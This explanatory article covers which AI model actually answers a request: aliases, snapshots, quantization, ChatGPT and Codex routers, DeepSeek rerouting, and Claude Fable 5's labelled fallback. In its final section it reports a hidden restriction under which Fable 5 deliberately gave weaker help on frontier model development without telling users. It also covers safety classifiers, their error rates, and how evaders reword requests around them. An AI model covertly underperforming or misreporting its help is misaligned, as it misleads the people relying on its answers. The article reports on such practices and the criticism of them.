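# Which AI model produced an output, and which model suits a task

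## What a model name refers to and why it matters which model answered

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Its predictions depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer sets during training. Even a little more training changes the weights, and with them the answers. Companies sell access to models under names like GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5 or DeepSeek V4 Pro. A name can refer to one fixed set of weights, to whichever version the company released last, or to a service that uses several models. The name therefore doesn't always identify exactly what customers get, although most assume it does.

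The provenance of an answer is the record of which model and version produced it, with what settings, and through whose service. Anyone who wants to know what wrote a text needs that record. So does anyone choosing a model from a public ranking, because the ranking helps only if the name in it refers to the same system as the name on the price list.

### From a question to an answer

Suppose a tenant types a question about a lease into a chat app. The app sends the model the question along with a system prompt, a block of instructions the tenant never sees (on tone or subjects to avoid, for example). It may also send earlier messages, search results or tools. The app's maker can change any of this at any time.

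The bundle may then pass through a router, software that decides which of several models will answer. OpenAI built one into ChatGPT. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, developed another that chooses a model based on each query's context, complexity and field. Early testers cut their costs by 30 to 50%, according to Sun Media's *AI模型名實不符引關注 恐衝擊服務合約及法律證據* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on models that do not match their names.

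From there the request goes to an endpoint, the address to which software sends requests for a named model. The company that runs the endpoint may not have developed the model. Some models are open-weight, meaning their developers have published the weights, and any firm with enough hardware can become a host by running such a model and selling access to it. The host decides which copy of the weights to load and at what precision. Some hosts use quantization, which means storing the weights at lower precision to cut costs. A model with 552 billion weights takes up about 1,100 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 276 at 4 bits. The rounding slightly changes the model's predictions, and on some prompts it changes the answer. When Sun Media reported on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts, in July 2026, it allowed quantized weights unless customers switched the option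 off.

The model comes last. A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, which developers usually mark with a number or a date, as in gpt-4o-2024-08-06. An alias is a name that the provider can switch from one snapshot to another. If the tenant's app asked for an alias, it got whichever snapshot the provider had assigned to that name that day. The answer then returns to the app, perhaps through a safety filter, and the app displays it under whatever label its maker has chosen.

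An unchanged name can therefore hide four quite different situations:

- Another model answers. The weights are different, and the model may be smaller or come from another developer.
- The same model runs at lower precision, because the host has quantized it.
- The alias moves to a new snapshot, usually one that the developer considers an improvement.
- Hidden instructions alter the same model. The weights are exactly those that the user asked for, but a new system prompt makes the answers shorter, more cautious or more talkative.

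The remedies also differ. Pinning, which means requesting one exact snapshot by name, protects a customer against an alias that moves to a new snapshot. It doesn't help when an app rewrites its system prompt, and it protects against substitution or quantization only if the host honours the request.

### DeepSeek and the name V4 Pro

The distinction between moving an alias and substituting a different model is not always clear, as DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, showed in September 2026. On 10 September it released V4.1 Flash, a cheap model of a new design. In its release notice, DeepSeek (2026) announced that all requests for deepseek-v4-pro, until then its top model, would go to V4.1 Flash at Flash's lower rates from 04:00 UTC on 14 September until a V4.1 Pro came out. TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026) also reported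 the change. DeepSeek told its API users, the customers who reach the model from their own software, that Flash had "comprehensively surpassed V4 Pro across all key metrics", according to the text of an email that a forum user, lionkor (2026), posted in *DeepSeek v4 Pro discontinuation (email)*.

DeepSeek then dropped the plan, writing in its *Change Log* (2026) that "in response to user demand" it would keep V4 Pro available after 14 September, with billing unchanged. In November the release notice still described the cancelled plan, so someone who checked the press reports against that notice could have confirmed a switch that DeepSeek had called off.

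Developers had objected to the rerouting before it was reversed. The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026) quoted one who said that a company with a workflow validated on V4 Pro may not want to start testing Flash in production. Another developer, who ran education software, had to repeat a content-safety review whenever the underlying model changed. The AI Downside also acknowledged two arguments for rerouting. A retired name that returns an error breaks every program that uses it, and Flash cost roughly a third as much for output.

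DeepSeek's own scores support the developers. V4.1 Flash beat V4 Pro on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work (90.6 against 87.9), and on CyberGym, a security test (88.1 against 83.3). But V4 Pro did better without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. It scored 42.7, while V4.1 Flash scored 36.8, or 39.1 on the text-only questions. On this evidence, a customer who had used V4 Pro to answer hard questions without tools would have paid less for V4.1 Flash but got a weaker model for that work.

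Other DeepSeek names did come to refer to different models. The company retired V4 Flash with the September release and, for compatibility, temporarily routed requests for deepseek-v4-flash to V4.1 Flash. On 17 October it moved the name deepseek-flash to a newer version of V4.1 Flash. Between May 2024 and April 2026, DeepSeek listed eleven successive versions behind the older name deepseek-chat, from V2-0517 to V4 Flash.

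Each host also handles model retirement in its own way. The cloud platform CloudBase (2026) told customers that it would withdraw DeepSeek V4 Flash in late September and automatically switch remaining users to V4-Flash-0731, the 31 July snapshot. At DeepSeek itself, the V4 Flash name already led to V4.1 Flash. After the switch, a CloudBase customer and a DeepSeek customer who both requested V4 Flash would therefore get different models, even if neither had changed their code.

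### What providers promise about fixed versions

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, makes the firmest written commitment. According to its *Model IDs and versioning*, every model ID refers to one snapshot, and Anthropic does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing ID. Some older models also have aliases, which can look just like snapshot IDs. For example, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated snapshot, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot. The commitment covers only the model. Anthropic reserves the right to change the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the software that picks words from the model's predictions), and warns that such updates occasionally cause small differences in behaviour.

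OpenAI likewise offers snapshots so that customers can "lock in a specific version", but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists only one for that model, the undated gpt-6-astra. The company also maintains names that it regularly reassigns to newer versions. One is chat-latest, which follows the model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists new versions of it on 5 May, 28 May, 24 June and 6 August 2026. OpenAI also makes small changes to models without changing which version a name refers to. In February it made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster without changing its weights. In March it fixed a bug in the part of GPT-5.4 that reads images and told customers that some uses might improve.

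Google sorts the names of its Gemini models into stable, preview, latest and experimental. A "latest" name is an alias, and Google promises two weeks' notice by email before pointing it to a different model. Google says stable models "usually don't change", and in July 2026 it gave gemini-3.5-flash as an example of a stable name. On 8 October, however, it deprecated that model and began routing requests for it to gemini-3.6-flash (Google, 2026). It also deprecated gemini-3.7-flash, released only eight weeks earlier, and now routes those requests to gemini-3.8-flash. Google thus put into effect the arrangement that DeepSeek's customers had resisted.

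All of these are sellers' statements about their own services. They are useful because a customer can hold a company to them, but they cover only requests that reach the company's endpoint under the documented name, not what an app or a reseller does with a request beforehand.

### Who needs to know

A buyer who tests a model before signing a contract wants to receive the model that passed the test. A researcher who repeats a study needs the snapshot that the original study used, because otherwise a different result may come from a different model rather than a mistake. *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, asked for a dated snapshot of a GPT-5 chat model for this reason. Someone tracing an error, such as an invented precedent in a court filing, has to know which system to examine. Identifying the system may also be a legal requirement. According to Sun Media, anyone who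 submits electronic evidence must be able to identify the system that produced it under US Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9) and section 63 of India's evidence act of 2023.

The same problem affects the much larger public that reads rankings, because a score applies only to the model and setup that were tested. On ProgramBench, a programming benchmark, the model behind deepseek-flash scored 20.3 in September, and its successor under the same name scored 29.1 in October. A table that listed deepseek-flash at 20.3 in September was accurate then, but a month later the name referred to a different model. Scores also depend on the prompts, tools, effort level and surrounding software used in the test. GPT-6 Astra alone has five effort levels, from low to max, and a customer who runs it on low does not get the performance that a tester measured on max.

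### Why one answer proves little

A customer who distrusts the label can send questions to the endpoint and study the answers, but a model doesn't have one fixed answer to each question. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. A model can therefore answer the same question differently each time, and its answer can also be identical to another model's. OpenAI's reference page *Backward compatibility* calls outputs "by their nature variable" and advises developers to use pinned versions and run their own tests.

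An invented example shows why a test may need many answers. A buyer pays for model A, which answers "blue" 60% of the time when asked to name a colour. A cheaper model, B, answers "blue" 40% of the time. The buyer asks once and gets "red". An answer other than "blue" is a little more likely from B, but an endpoint that really serves A would also give one 40% of the time.

So the buyer should ask repeatedly, in separate conversations, and fix in advance how few "blues" will count as suspicious. Two numbers describe how good such a rule is. The false-alarm rate is the share of honest endpoints that the test wrongly flags. Power is the probability that the test flags an endpoint that really does substitute. For models A and B they work out as follows:

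| Answers collected | Flag the endpoint if "blue" appears | False-alarm rate | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not at all | 40% | 60% |
| 10 | 3 times or fewer | 5% | 38% |
| 100 | 51 times or fewer | 4% | 99% |

With ten answers, the buyer can't keep false alarms rare without missing most substitutions, but a hundred answers are enough to tell the two models apart almost every time.

A host that cheats on only some requests is much harder to catch. If it sends a fifth of requests to model B, "blue" turns up 56% of the time, and the power of the hundred-answer test drops from 99% to about 18%. Restoring 99% power without raising the false alarm rate would take around 2,500 answers. When few endpoints cheat, many of those flagged can be honest, even with a good test. If five of 100 endpoints substituted another model on every request, the hundred-answer test would probably flag all five, along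 with about four honest ones.

To get the 60% figure, the buyer also has to run the genuine model with the same settings. A flag shows only that the answers do not match that reference. Model B would cause a mismatch, but so might a quantized copy of A, a newer snapshot of A, or A itself under a system prompt that mentions the sea.

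## How ChatGPT and Codex switched models during use

OpenAI announced that ChatGPT switches models, so users didn't need a statistical test on a hundred answers to learn this. Finding out which model had written a particular reply was much harder. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the practice changed four times, three times in ChatGPT and once in Codex, OpenAI's tool for writing and editing software. OpenAI developed the models, ran them and built the apps that displayed the answers, so no reseller or outside host was involved.

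### August 2025: GPT-5 replaces the menu

Until 7 August 2025, ChatGPT subscribers picked a model from a menu. The options included GPT-4o, a quick conversational model, and o3, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the menu a "very confusing mess" (Goldman, *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, 2025).

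GPT-5 put several models under one name. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, the document that describes the models and their safety tests, lists a fast model as the successor to GPT-4o and a "thinking" model as the successor to o3. A router chose between them based on the type of conversation, the complexity of the question, the need for tools and the user's stated intent. Adding "think hard about this" to a prompt counted as a request for the thinking model, so a few words could change which model answered. Once users reached their usage limit, a smaller "mini" version of each model took over.

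OpenAI also kept training the router on when people switched models by hand, which responses they preferred, and how often the answers were correct. The same question could therefore go to one model in August and another in October. Developers who used the API avoided the router, since they could request the thinking model or one of its smaller versions directly.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) presented the router as a relief for users, who no longer had to choose the "right" model, but many users disagreed. Some had lost a model their work depended on, and others had lost something closer to a companion. A third complaint was that the router sent everything to cheaper, weaker models. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quoted a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes that called the launch "the biggest bait-and-switch in AI history". *Sam Altman Addresses GPT-5 Rollout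 Issues, Brings Back GPT-4o for Users* reported that the router also malfunctioned on launch day, so some people who found GPT-5 disappointing that day may have been judging a model the router had chosen by mistake.

OpenAI gave in within days. By Sunday, 10 August, Altman had promised to bring back GPT-4o, give paying users 3,000 reasoning messages a week and show which model was answering. The company repaired the router and restored a menu with an Auto mode, which used the router, and Fast and Thinking modes, which let users bypass it. The menu also included optional older models. Altman admitted that suddenly withdrawing models people relied on for work had been "a mistake".

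Outsiders could only guess how the router handled a given question. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told Goldman that it probably split some queries between models, which would explain answers that contradicted themselves, but couldn't confirm this. William Falcon, who runs Lightning AI, pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether GPT-4 had used a router too.

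### September 2025: single messages leave GPT-4o

Subscribers who had won GPT-4o back soon found that another model sometimes answered instead. One wrote on OpenAI's developer forum, in *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, that after creative or emotionally intense prompts, a reply would arrive labeled "GPT-5 used" while the menu still showed GPT-4o. The tone also became more polished and less spontaneous. Nield, in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, reported that users, one of whom called the model picker "basically UI theater", couldn't turn the switching off and that it was hard to tell when it happened.

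Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that OpenAI was testing a safety router, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on 28 September. When a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", the system could switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such moments. Switching happened message by message and was temporary. Turley wrote that "ChatGPT will tell you which model is active when asked".

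OpenAI had announced beforehand that ChatGPT would switch models, but only for people in acute distress. According to heise online's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics*, nobody outside the company knew how sensitive a topic had to be to trigger a switch. The difference between a sensitive topic and acute distress matters to a novelist, because a scene about guilt is emotional but isn't a sign of distress.

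Users could not reliably identify the active model by asking ChatGPT. The router chose a model separately for each message, so the question could go to a different model from the one that had written the previous reply. A user might receive an emotional answer from GPT-5, ask which model was active, and be told correctly by GPT-4o that it was GPT-4o. A model can also get its own name wrong, since it generates statements about itself in the same way as any other text. OpenAI wrote on a help page that the model name given in a reply could be "mistaken or generic", and that the "Used GPT-5" note it placed under rerouted replies was "the source of truth".

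A participant in *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)*, a forum thread started by Diana (2025), quoted that page. Another complained that the note was almost invisible, because on a desktop computer it appeared only when the user pointed at a small information icon, and the mobile app didn't show it at all. The same person claimed to have screenshots of ordinary prompts that had gone to GPT-5, and suspected that OpenAI was doing this to save money. Such screenshots could show that the router redirected more kinds of prompts than OpenAI had described, but not the reason it did so.

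Diana had tried to detect a change from the writing alone by scoring GPT-4o's fiction on seven criteria, such as subtext and inner voice. The score fell from 14 out of 14 in early October to 4 out of 14 on 11 October. But Diana had chosen the criteria and the examples, and the fall could also have come from a new snapshot of GPT-4o, a new system prompt or chance. A visible note under every rerouted reply would at least have let Diana confirm or rule out rerouting.

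That month OpenAI also changed which model handled the sensitive messages. It had been sending them to reasoning models, but OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) announced that it would use a different model for users who had selected GPT-5 Auto or a model without reasoning.

### December 2025: free users lose the router

On 11 December OpenAI removed automatic switching to reasoning for people on the Free plan and on Go, which cost $5 a month. These users then got GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest and cheapest model in its series, unless they selected Thinking from a menu. OpenAI said in its release note that the purpose was "to maximize choice", as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. Plus and Pro subscribers kept automatic switching.

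WIRED first reported the rollback, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* drew on its report. The router had raised the use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. Altman gave those figures shortly after the launch, so they don't show how much free users relied on reasoning by December.

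The evidence for the reasons behind the removal varies in quality. A source familiar with the matter attributed it to a drop in daily users, because reasoning models could take minutes to answer and people didn't want to wait. OpenAI told WIRED that, according to user feedback, Free and Go users preferred the ordinary chat experience. The Decoder and Gizmodo also cited cost, a plausible inference because OpenAI spent more to answer each question that the router sent to a reasoning model.

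Altman's figures also show that, on average, the router moved free users onto more expensive models. Removing it put them on the cheapest model by default. This counts against the suspicion in August that the router was meant to push people onto cheap models. However, a subscriber who used to pick o3 for everything may well have received weaker answers from the router, even while millions of others got stronger ones.

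The same change ended the distress routing for Free and Go users. OpenAI said a second model was no longer necessary because GPT-5.2 Instant did better on safety benchmarks.

### February 2026: GPT-5.2 answers for GPT-5.3-Codex

The next switch affected programmers. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) described it as OpenAI's most capable coding model and 25% faster. It was also the first model that OpenAI treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. A model that can find security holes can help people repair them or break in through them, and the request may read the same in both cases.

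OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes how OpenAI monitored conversations in two stages. A fast classifier picked out anything to do with cybersecurity, then a slower model judged whether the content was harmful or risky enough to block. OpenAI listed "routing some high-risk traffic to less capable models" among the uses of these judgments. This is a fallback, in which a check blocks the first model and another model takes over the request.

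The second stage made many mistakes in OpenAI's tests. It caught 77.8% of the prompts it should have flagged, but only 37.1% of its flags on prompts were correct. For the model's responses, the figures were 88.8% and 24.1%, so about three in four flagged responses should have passed. OpenAI had filled the test with hard cases, including borderline requests and attacks that had fooled an earlier monitor, so the error rates for everyday programming could be quite different. Everyday requests are easier to judge, but so few are dangerous that many flags can still be false, as with tests of mostly honest endpoints. OpenAI accepted that it would sometimes block harmless work to miss fewer dangerous requests.

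*Ask HN* (2026), a post on the programmers' forum Hacker News, describes a change that one Pro subscriber noticed on 12 February while using GPT-5.3-Codex. Codex worked normally in the morning, but in the afternoon it became much slower and its replies had a "very different feeling". The subscriber switched on Codex's logs, which recorded the data coming back from OpenAI's server. The model field was "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11" in the entry that marked the end of a response.

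That field is much better evidence than the slowness. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, another user had found on launch day that GPT-5.3-Codex itself was about three times slower than its predecessor. Anyone judging by speed alone might have mistaken the real model for the substitute. The log identified an exact snapshot, and the company that provided it had made the switch itself and had no obvious reason to invent a less flattering answer.

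OpenAI's system card mentioned the fallback on the day of release, but few programmers read system cards. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published the same day for the people most likely to set off the monitor, warned that legitimate security work might suffer while the company adjusted its classifiers, but did not mention that another model might answer.

After the complaints, OpenAI directed affected users to a page where they could verify their identity and regain access. It also promised notices in every version of Codex to "make users aware that they are being rerouted". Programmers discussing the case said a bug at OpenAI, apparently soon fixed, had wrongly flagged some users for cyber abuse. The subscriber who had found the log entry completed the identity check but later reported that the switch had returned.

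By April, OpenAI's documentation described the notices. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, reported from it that a rerouted user would see a message in the product and could also check the model field in the logs. API customers needed no such notice, because a suspicious API request would return an error with the code "cyber_policy" instead of being rerouted to another model.

### Cost, care and the paying user's choice

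Automatic switching can save time and money because a reasoning model may spend minutes on a question that a fast one answers equally well in seconds, and most people don't know which of their questions need the extra time. Jiaxuan You said a company with a router can also save money by continuing to use older models for questions whose answers haven't changed. Robert Nishihara of the software company Anyscale added that a provider can upgrade one part of such a system without disturbing the rest. Both practices help the provider, but they make it harder for a user to know which model produced an answer.

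Platformer objected that users have little reason to trust a company to choose a model for them when the company pays for the more expensive one. Altman's figures weaken that objection for August 2025 but don't remove it, because OpenAI controlled how readily the router picked a reasoning model and could change that setting without anyone outside noticing.

Protecting people in distress is a stronger reason to override a user's choice of model. The Decoder recalled that OpenAI had withdrawn a GPT-4o update that made the model so flattering that it affirmed destructive emotions, including suicidal ones. By the time OpenAI introduced the safety router, it also faced lawsuits in the United States, including one claiming that ChatGPT had helped a teenager commit suicide. Someone in distress is unlikely to open a menu and look for the most careful model, so a router that needed permission would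 miss many of the people it was meant to protect.

It is less clear how much the router itself helped. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut the responses that fell short of the company's standards by 65 to 80%, but that reduction came from retraining ChatGPT's default model. If anything, it suggests that a provider can train the model most people already use to handle these conversations, which is the argument OpenAI made in December when it dropped distress routing for free users. Routing still had a purpose for subscribers who had chosen GPT-4o, because retraining the default model did nothing for them.

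However, people had paid for access to one model and received another. Switching also makes results harder to reproduce. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a fast model answers 60% of a set of test questions correctly and a reasoning model answers 90%. If the router sends 10% of the questions to the reasoning model, ChatGPT scores 63%. If OpenAI adjusts the router to send 30% there, the score rises to 69%. A teacher or company that ran the test before and after the change would mistake the new router setting for an improvement in the models.

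The reasons for switching models don't justify hiding the switch. OpenAI already knew which model had handled each message, and adding a line of text under the reply would take very little work. Before promising notices in Codex, OpenAI presumably weighed the risk that they would alert attackers to the monitor and prompt them to reword their requests. Anthropic later released a fallback with a visible label. A notice lets subscribers discard the answer, or at least stop blaming the wrong model for it, even though they still don't get the model they paid for.

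### What users see in late 2026

Plus and Pro subscribers have since lost the router as well, in two steps recorded in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). In June OpenAI reduced their menu to effort levels (Instant, Medium, High and further levels for Pro), with a setting that let ChatGPT move from Instant to Medium automatically. On 14 September, 13 months after the router's debut, it ended automatic switching from Instant to reasoning on both plans. ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety purposes", but OpenAI did not specify in that entry what triggers such a switch or how the app marks it.

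Even users who choose by hand pick a level rather than a named model. Since 7 October, the levels from Instant to Extra High have run on GPT-6 Sol for Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users, while the Pro level runs on GPT-6 Astra. Free and Go users get GPT-6 Luna. Anyone citing the model behind a reply therefore has to check the plan, level and date against the release notes.

Older conversations are even harder to trace. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.2 from ChatGPT in June, chats that had used it continued automatically on GPT-5.5, so a single conversation can contain output from both models. In July, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5 Instant Mini for people who had reached their usage limit, and left it out of the menu because it was only a fallback.

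Codex is more explicit, listing models by name. In September, OpenAI announced that the desktop app keeps the model a user selects manually. OpenAI has also changed how it handles flagged requests. In June, it described a message that warned Codex and API users of an extra safety check and let them choose whether to retry with a faster, possibly less capable model. By late July, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* described only delayed or withheld answers for flagged requests in ChatGPT, Codex and the API.

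The API still returns an error for suspicious cybersecurity requests, but a model name doesn't always refer to the same model there either. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* tells customers of its specialised security models that what an alias refers to can change and depends on the access OpenAI has approved for them. Two of those customers could send the same alias on the same day and reach different models.

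## Claude Fable 5's labelled fallback and its hidden restriction

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, four months after a subscriber found GPT-5.2 answering for GPT-5.3-Codex. Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to vetted partners, but adds extra safeguards for general use. Requests about cybersecurity or biology also went to a different, older model, but Anthropic notified users when this happened. Fable 5 still handled requests about developing frontier language models, the most capable kind, but gave deliberately less effective help without notifying users.

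### The fallback to Opus 4.8

Classifiers, which are separate AI systems, check requests to Fable 5 and can stop it from answering. At launch Anthropic announced classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (collecting a model's outputs to train a competing one). When a classifier flagged a request in one of the apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and a notice told the user which model had answered.

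Anthropic tuned the classifiers to be cautious, knowing they would also catch harmless requests, and reported that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. They triggered far more often in some kinds of work. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the test of command-line work, 20.9% of Fable 5's trials ran into a refusal, and Opus 4.8 did the rest of the task, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5's listed score of 84.3% is therefore the joint result of two models. It falls between the scores of Opus 4.8 (82.7%) and Mythos 5 (88.0%).

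Fable 5 and Mythos 5 scored almost the same (80% and 80.3%) on SWE-bench Pro, which consists of ordinary software repairs. Anthropic published no separate ProgramBench score for Fable 5, because the cybersecurity classifiers block that benchmark's task of rebuilding a program from its compiled file. A buyer can therefore use Mythos 5's scores to estimate roughly how well Fable 5 repairs software, but would be quite wrong to use them for rebuilding programs.

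The launch estimate also soon became outdated. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and later restored it with a new classifier. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic acknowledged that this classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

### The record attached to each answer

Customers who reach Claude through the API get no second model unless they ask for one. By default a flagged request comes back as a refusal, usually with a category such as "cyber". If the customer has switched on fallback for that request, the answer arrives with a record of which models handled it. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* documents its parts:

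- The requested model has no field of its own. Its name appears in the record if that model answered or declined, but otherwise only in the customer's copy of the request.
- The model field identifies the model that produced the returned message.
- A marker, which Anthropic calls a fallback block, sits at each point where one model's output gives way to another's. It contains the name of the model that declined, the exact ID of the one that took over, and the category of the refusal.
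- A list called usage.iterations has an entry for every attempt, with the model and the number of tokens it read and wrote.

In Anthropic's example, a customer requests Fable 5 and a classifier flags the request as "cyber". The model field contains claude-opus-4-8, and the marker shows a switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. The usage list has one entry for Fable 5, with 535 tokens read and none written, and another for Opus 4.8, with 412 read and 264 written. Anthropic bills from this list at the rate of the model that ran each attempt, so both it and the customer have a reason to want the list to be accurate. Anthropic doesn't charge for a "cyber" refusal that comes before any output, so this customer pays only for Opus 4.8's answer.

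The marker alone isn't enough to identify the model. After a conversation has fallen back once, the API keeps a record for about an hour of which model answered and sends later turns straight to it. Otherwise the customer could pay repeatedly for attempts that a classifier would predictably stop. Those later turns have no marker because no model declines and no switch occurs.

Suppose a conversation has ten questions and Fable 5 declines the third. Opus 4.8 answers the third question and, within the hour, the remaining seven, but only the third answer carries a marker. A program that counted markers would attribute one answer to Opus 4.8 instead of eight.

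In that conversation the model field would still be correct throughout. It can mislead in streaming, where an app displays text as the model writes it, because the response opens with the name of the requested model. If a classifier intervenes halfway through, Opus 4.8 continues from the text Fable 5 has already written. The name at the start remains Fable 5, though here a marker separates the two models' text.

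| | Fable 5 declines before writing anything | A later turn goes straight to Opus 4.8 | A classifier stops Fable 5 partway through a streamed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model named at the start | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
| Marker | yes | no | yes |
| Attempts in the usage list | Fable 5, then Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 only, tagged as a fallback | Fable 5, then Opus 4.8 |

Only the usage list shows the fallback in all three cases, so Anthropic's launch-day guide for developers, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), recommended it as the definitive check. The customer also has to look at why the response ended, because when every model declines, the list shows the last refusal as a fallback too.

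Longer jobs need a record of which model answered each call, because many programs now divide a task among several agents, each a model that works through its part in many steps. The agents send their own requests, and a refusal switches only the agent that received it to another model. Bricken and colleagues gave the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, where one subagent can drop to Opus while the rest of the session stays on Fable 5. If five agents each write part of a program and one of them triggers a classifier, the finished program may contain four parts by Fable 5 and one by Opus 4.8, so no single model name would be correct for the whole program.

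Researchers who test models face the same difficulty, since a test may consist of thousands of calls. Inspect, a testing tool from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has documented support for Anthropic's fallback and records which model produced each output. Anyone who receives such a record second-hand still has to trust that nobody has edited it. Signed records are meant to remove this weakness.

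### A restriction that left no trace

Anthropic disclosed Fable 5's restriction on language-model development in the model's 319-page system card, on page 13 according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The launch announcement did not list the restriction among the model's new safeguards.

Anthropic revised this passage of the card on 11 June, but Willison (2026) quotes the original in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, and Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* has matching text. The original passage covered requests "targeting frontier LLM development", such as building the software for a model's first and largest round of training, connecting many machines for a training run, or designing AI chips. Unlike the other safeguards, the ones for these requests would "not be visible to the user",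 and Fable 5 would "not fall back to a different model".

The passage listed three examples of how Anthropic could make the help less effective:

- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives.
- Steering vectors are sets of numbers that the provider adds to the model's internal calculations to push its answers in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights, often extra ones, and leaves the rest as they were.

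Anthropic did not say in the passage which of these it used. In the revised card, it described the first version as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities".

Suppose an engineer had asked Fable 5 on launch day how to spread a training run over thousands of chips, and the restriction had applied. The model field would have contained claude-fable-5, and the response would have had no marker and no fallback entry in the usage list, because no other model took part. Every field would have been accurate, but the engineer would not have known that the answer was deliberately weak. Even a correct, signed model name shows only which model answered, not whether the provider limited its performance.

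The case most resembles a hidden system prompt, but steering and fine-tuning go further because they change the model's calculations rather than its input text. If Anthropic used extra weights, it is debatable whether the restricted requests reached the same model. A customer can't tell whether Anthropic's promise to leave existing model IDs unchanged covers an addition that the company turns on for only some requests.

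Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. This can't be compared directly with the 5% figure for fallbacks, which counts sessions. The restriction could also have affected some customers much more than the average. If all the affected requests had come from 0.1% of organisations, and those organisations had sent an average amount of traffic, the restriction would have applied to 30% of their requests. AI developers probably send far more than average, which would lower the share, but it could still have been substantial for a laboratory that trains language models.

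Statistical testing would hardly have helped other customers detect the restriction. Someone who sent 1,000 requests typical of Claude's traffic would probably not have encountered it once. Even a tester who knew which topics to ask about would have needed answers from an unrestricted copy of the model for comparison, and Anthropic controlled access to such copies.

### Objections and Anthropic's reversal

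Criticism began within hours of the release. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, calling it "appalling" to lose access to the best models for research in "an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, wrote that "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies. Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research that might conflict with its developer's goals.

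Other critics opposed the restriction whether or not users could see it. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its top model for frontier research while hindering everyone else who tried to do the same. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, feared that the restriction would hold back medical research that depends on AI.

Anthropic limited such help out of concern that other developers might build equally dangerous systems faster, without equally good safeguards. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but they would not stop developers who were willing to break them. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) considered it legitimate for Anthropic to keep competitors from using Fable 5 in this way, even if part of the motive was commercial, but thought the serious mistake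 was doing so without telling the user.

That distinction is sound, because a researcher who gets a refusal can turn to another model or company, while one who gets a weakened answer may build on it or conclude that the method doesn't work. The secrecy also affects answers that Anthropic didn't weaken, because a user who has read page 13 can't tell an ordinary failure from a deliberate one. A tester who got a low score from Fable 5 on AI research tasks would have had the same problem.

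On 10 June Anthropic told Fortune that it would make the restriction visible. A spokesperson apologised and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff." *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduced a longer statement explaining why Anthropic had hidden the restriction. The statement said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one can be aimed more narrowly, and this had let the company release the model quickly "with very few false positives".

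This argument has some merit because, as with the notices in Codex, an evader can reword a request until the notice stops appearing. A classifier has to cover more wordings to withstand that, so it will also catch more harmless requests. Anthropic warned Fortune that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers.

But only Anthropic could count the false positives of a hidden restriction. People whose requests were wrongly restricted couldn't complain, because they didn't know. The secrecy probably also worked least well against the developers Anthropic worried about most. A company that trains large models can measure whether training software runs as fast as it should, which a doctoral student with a small computing budget often can't do.

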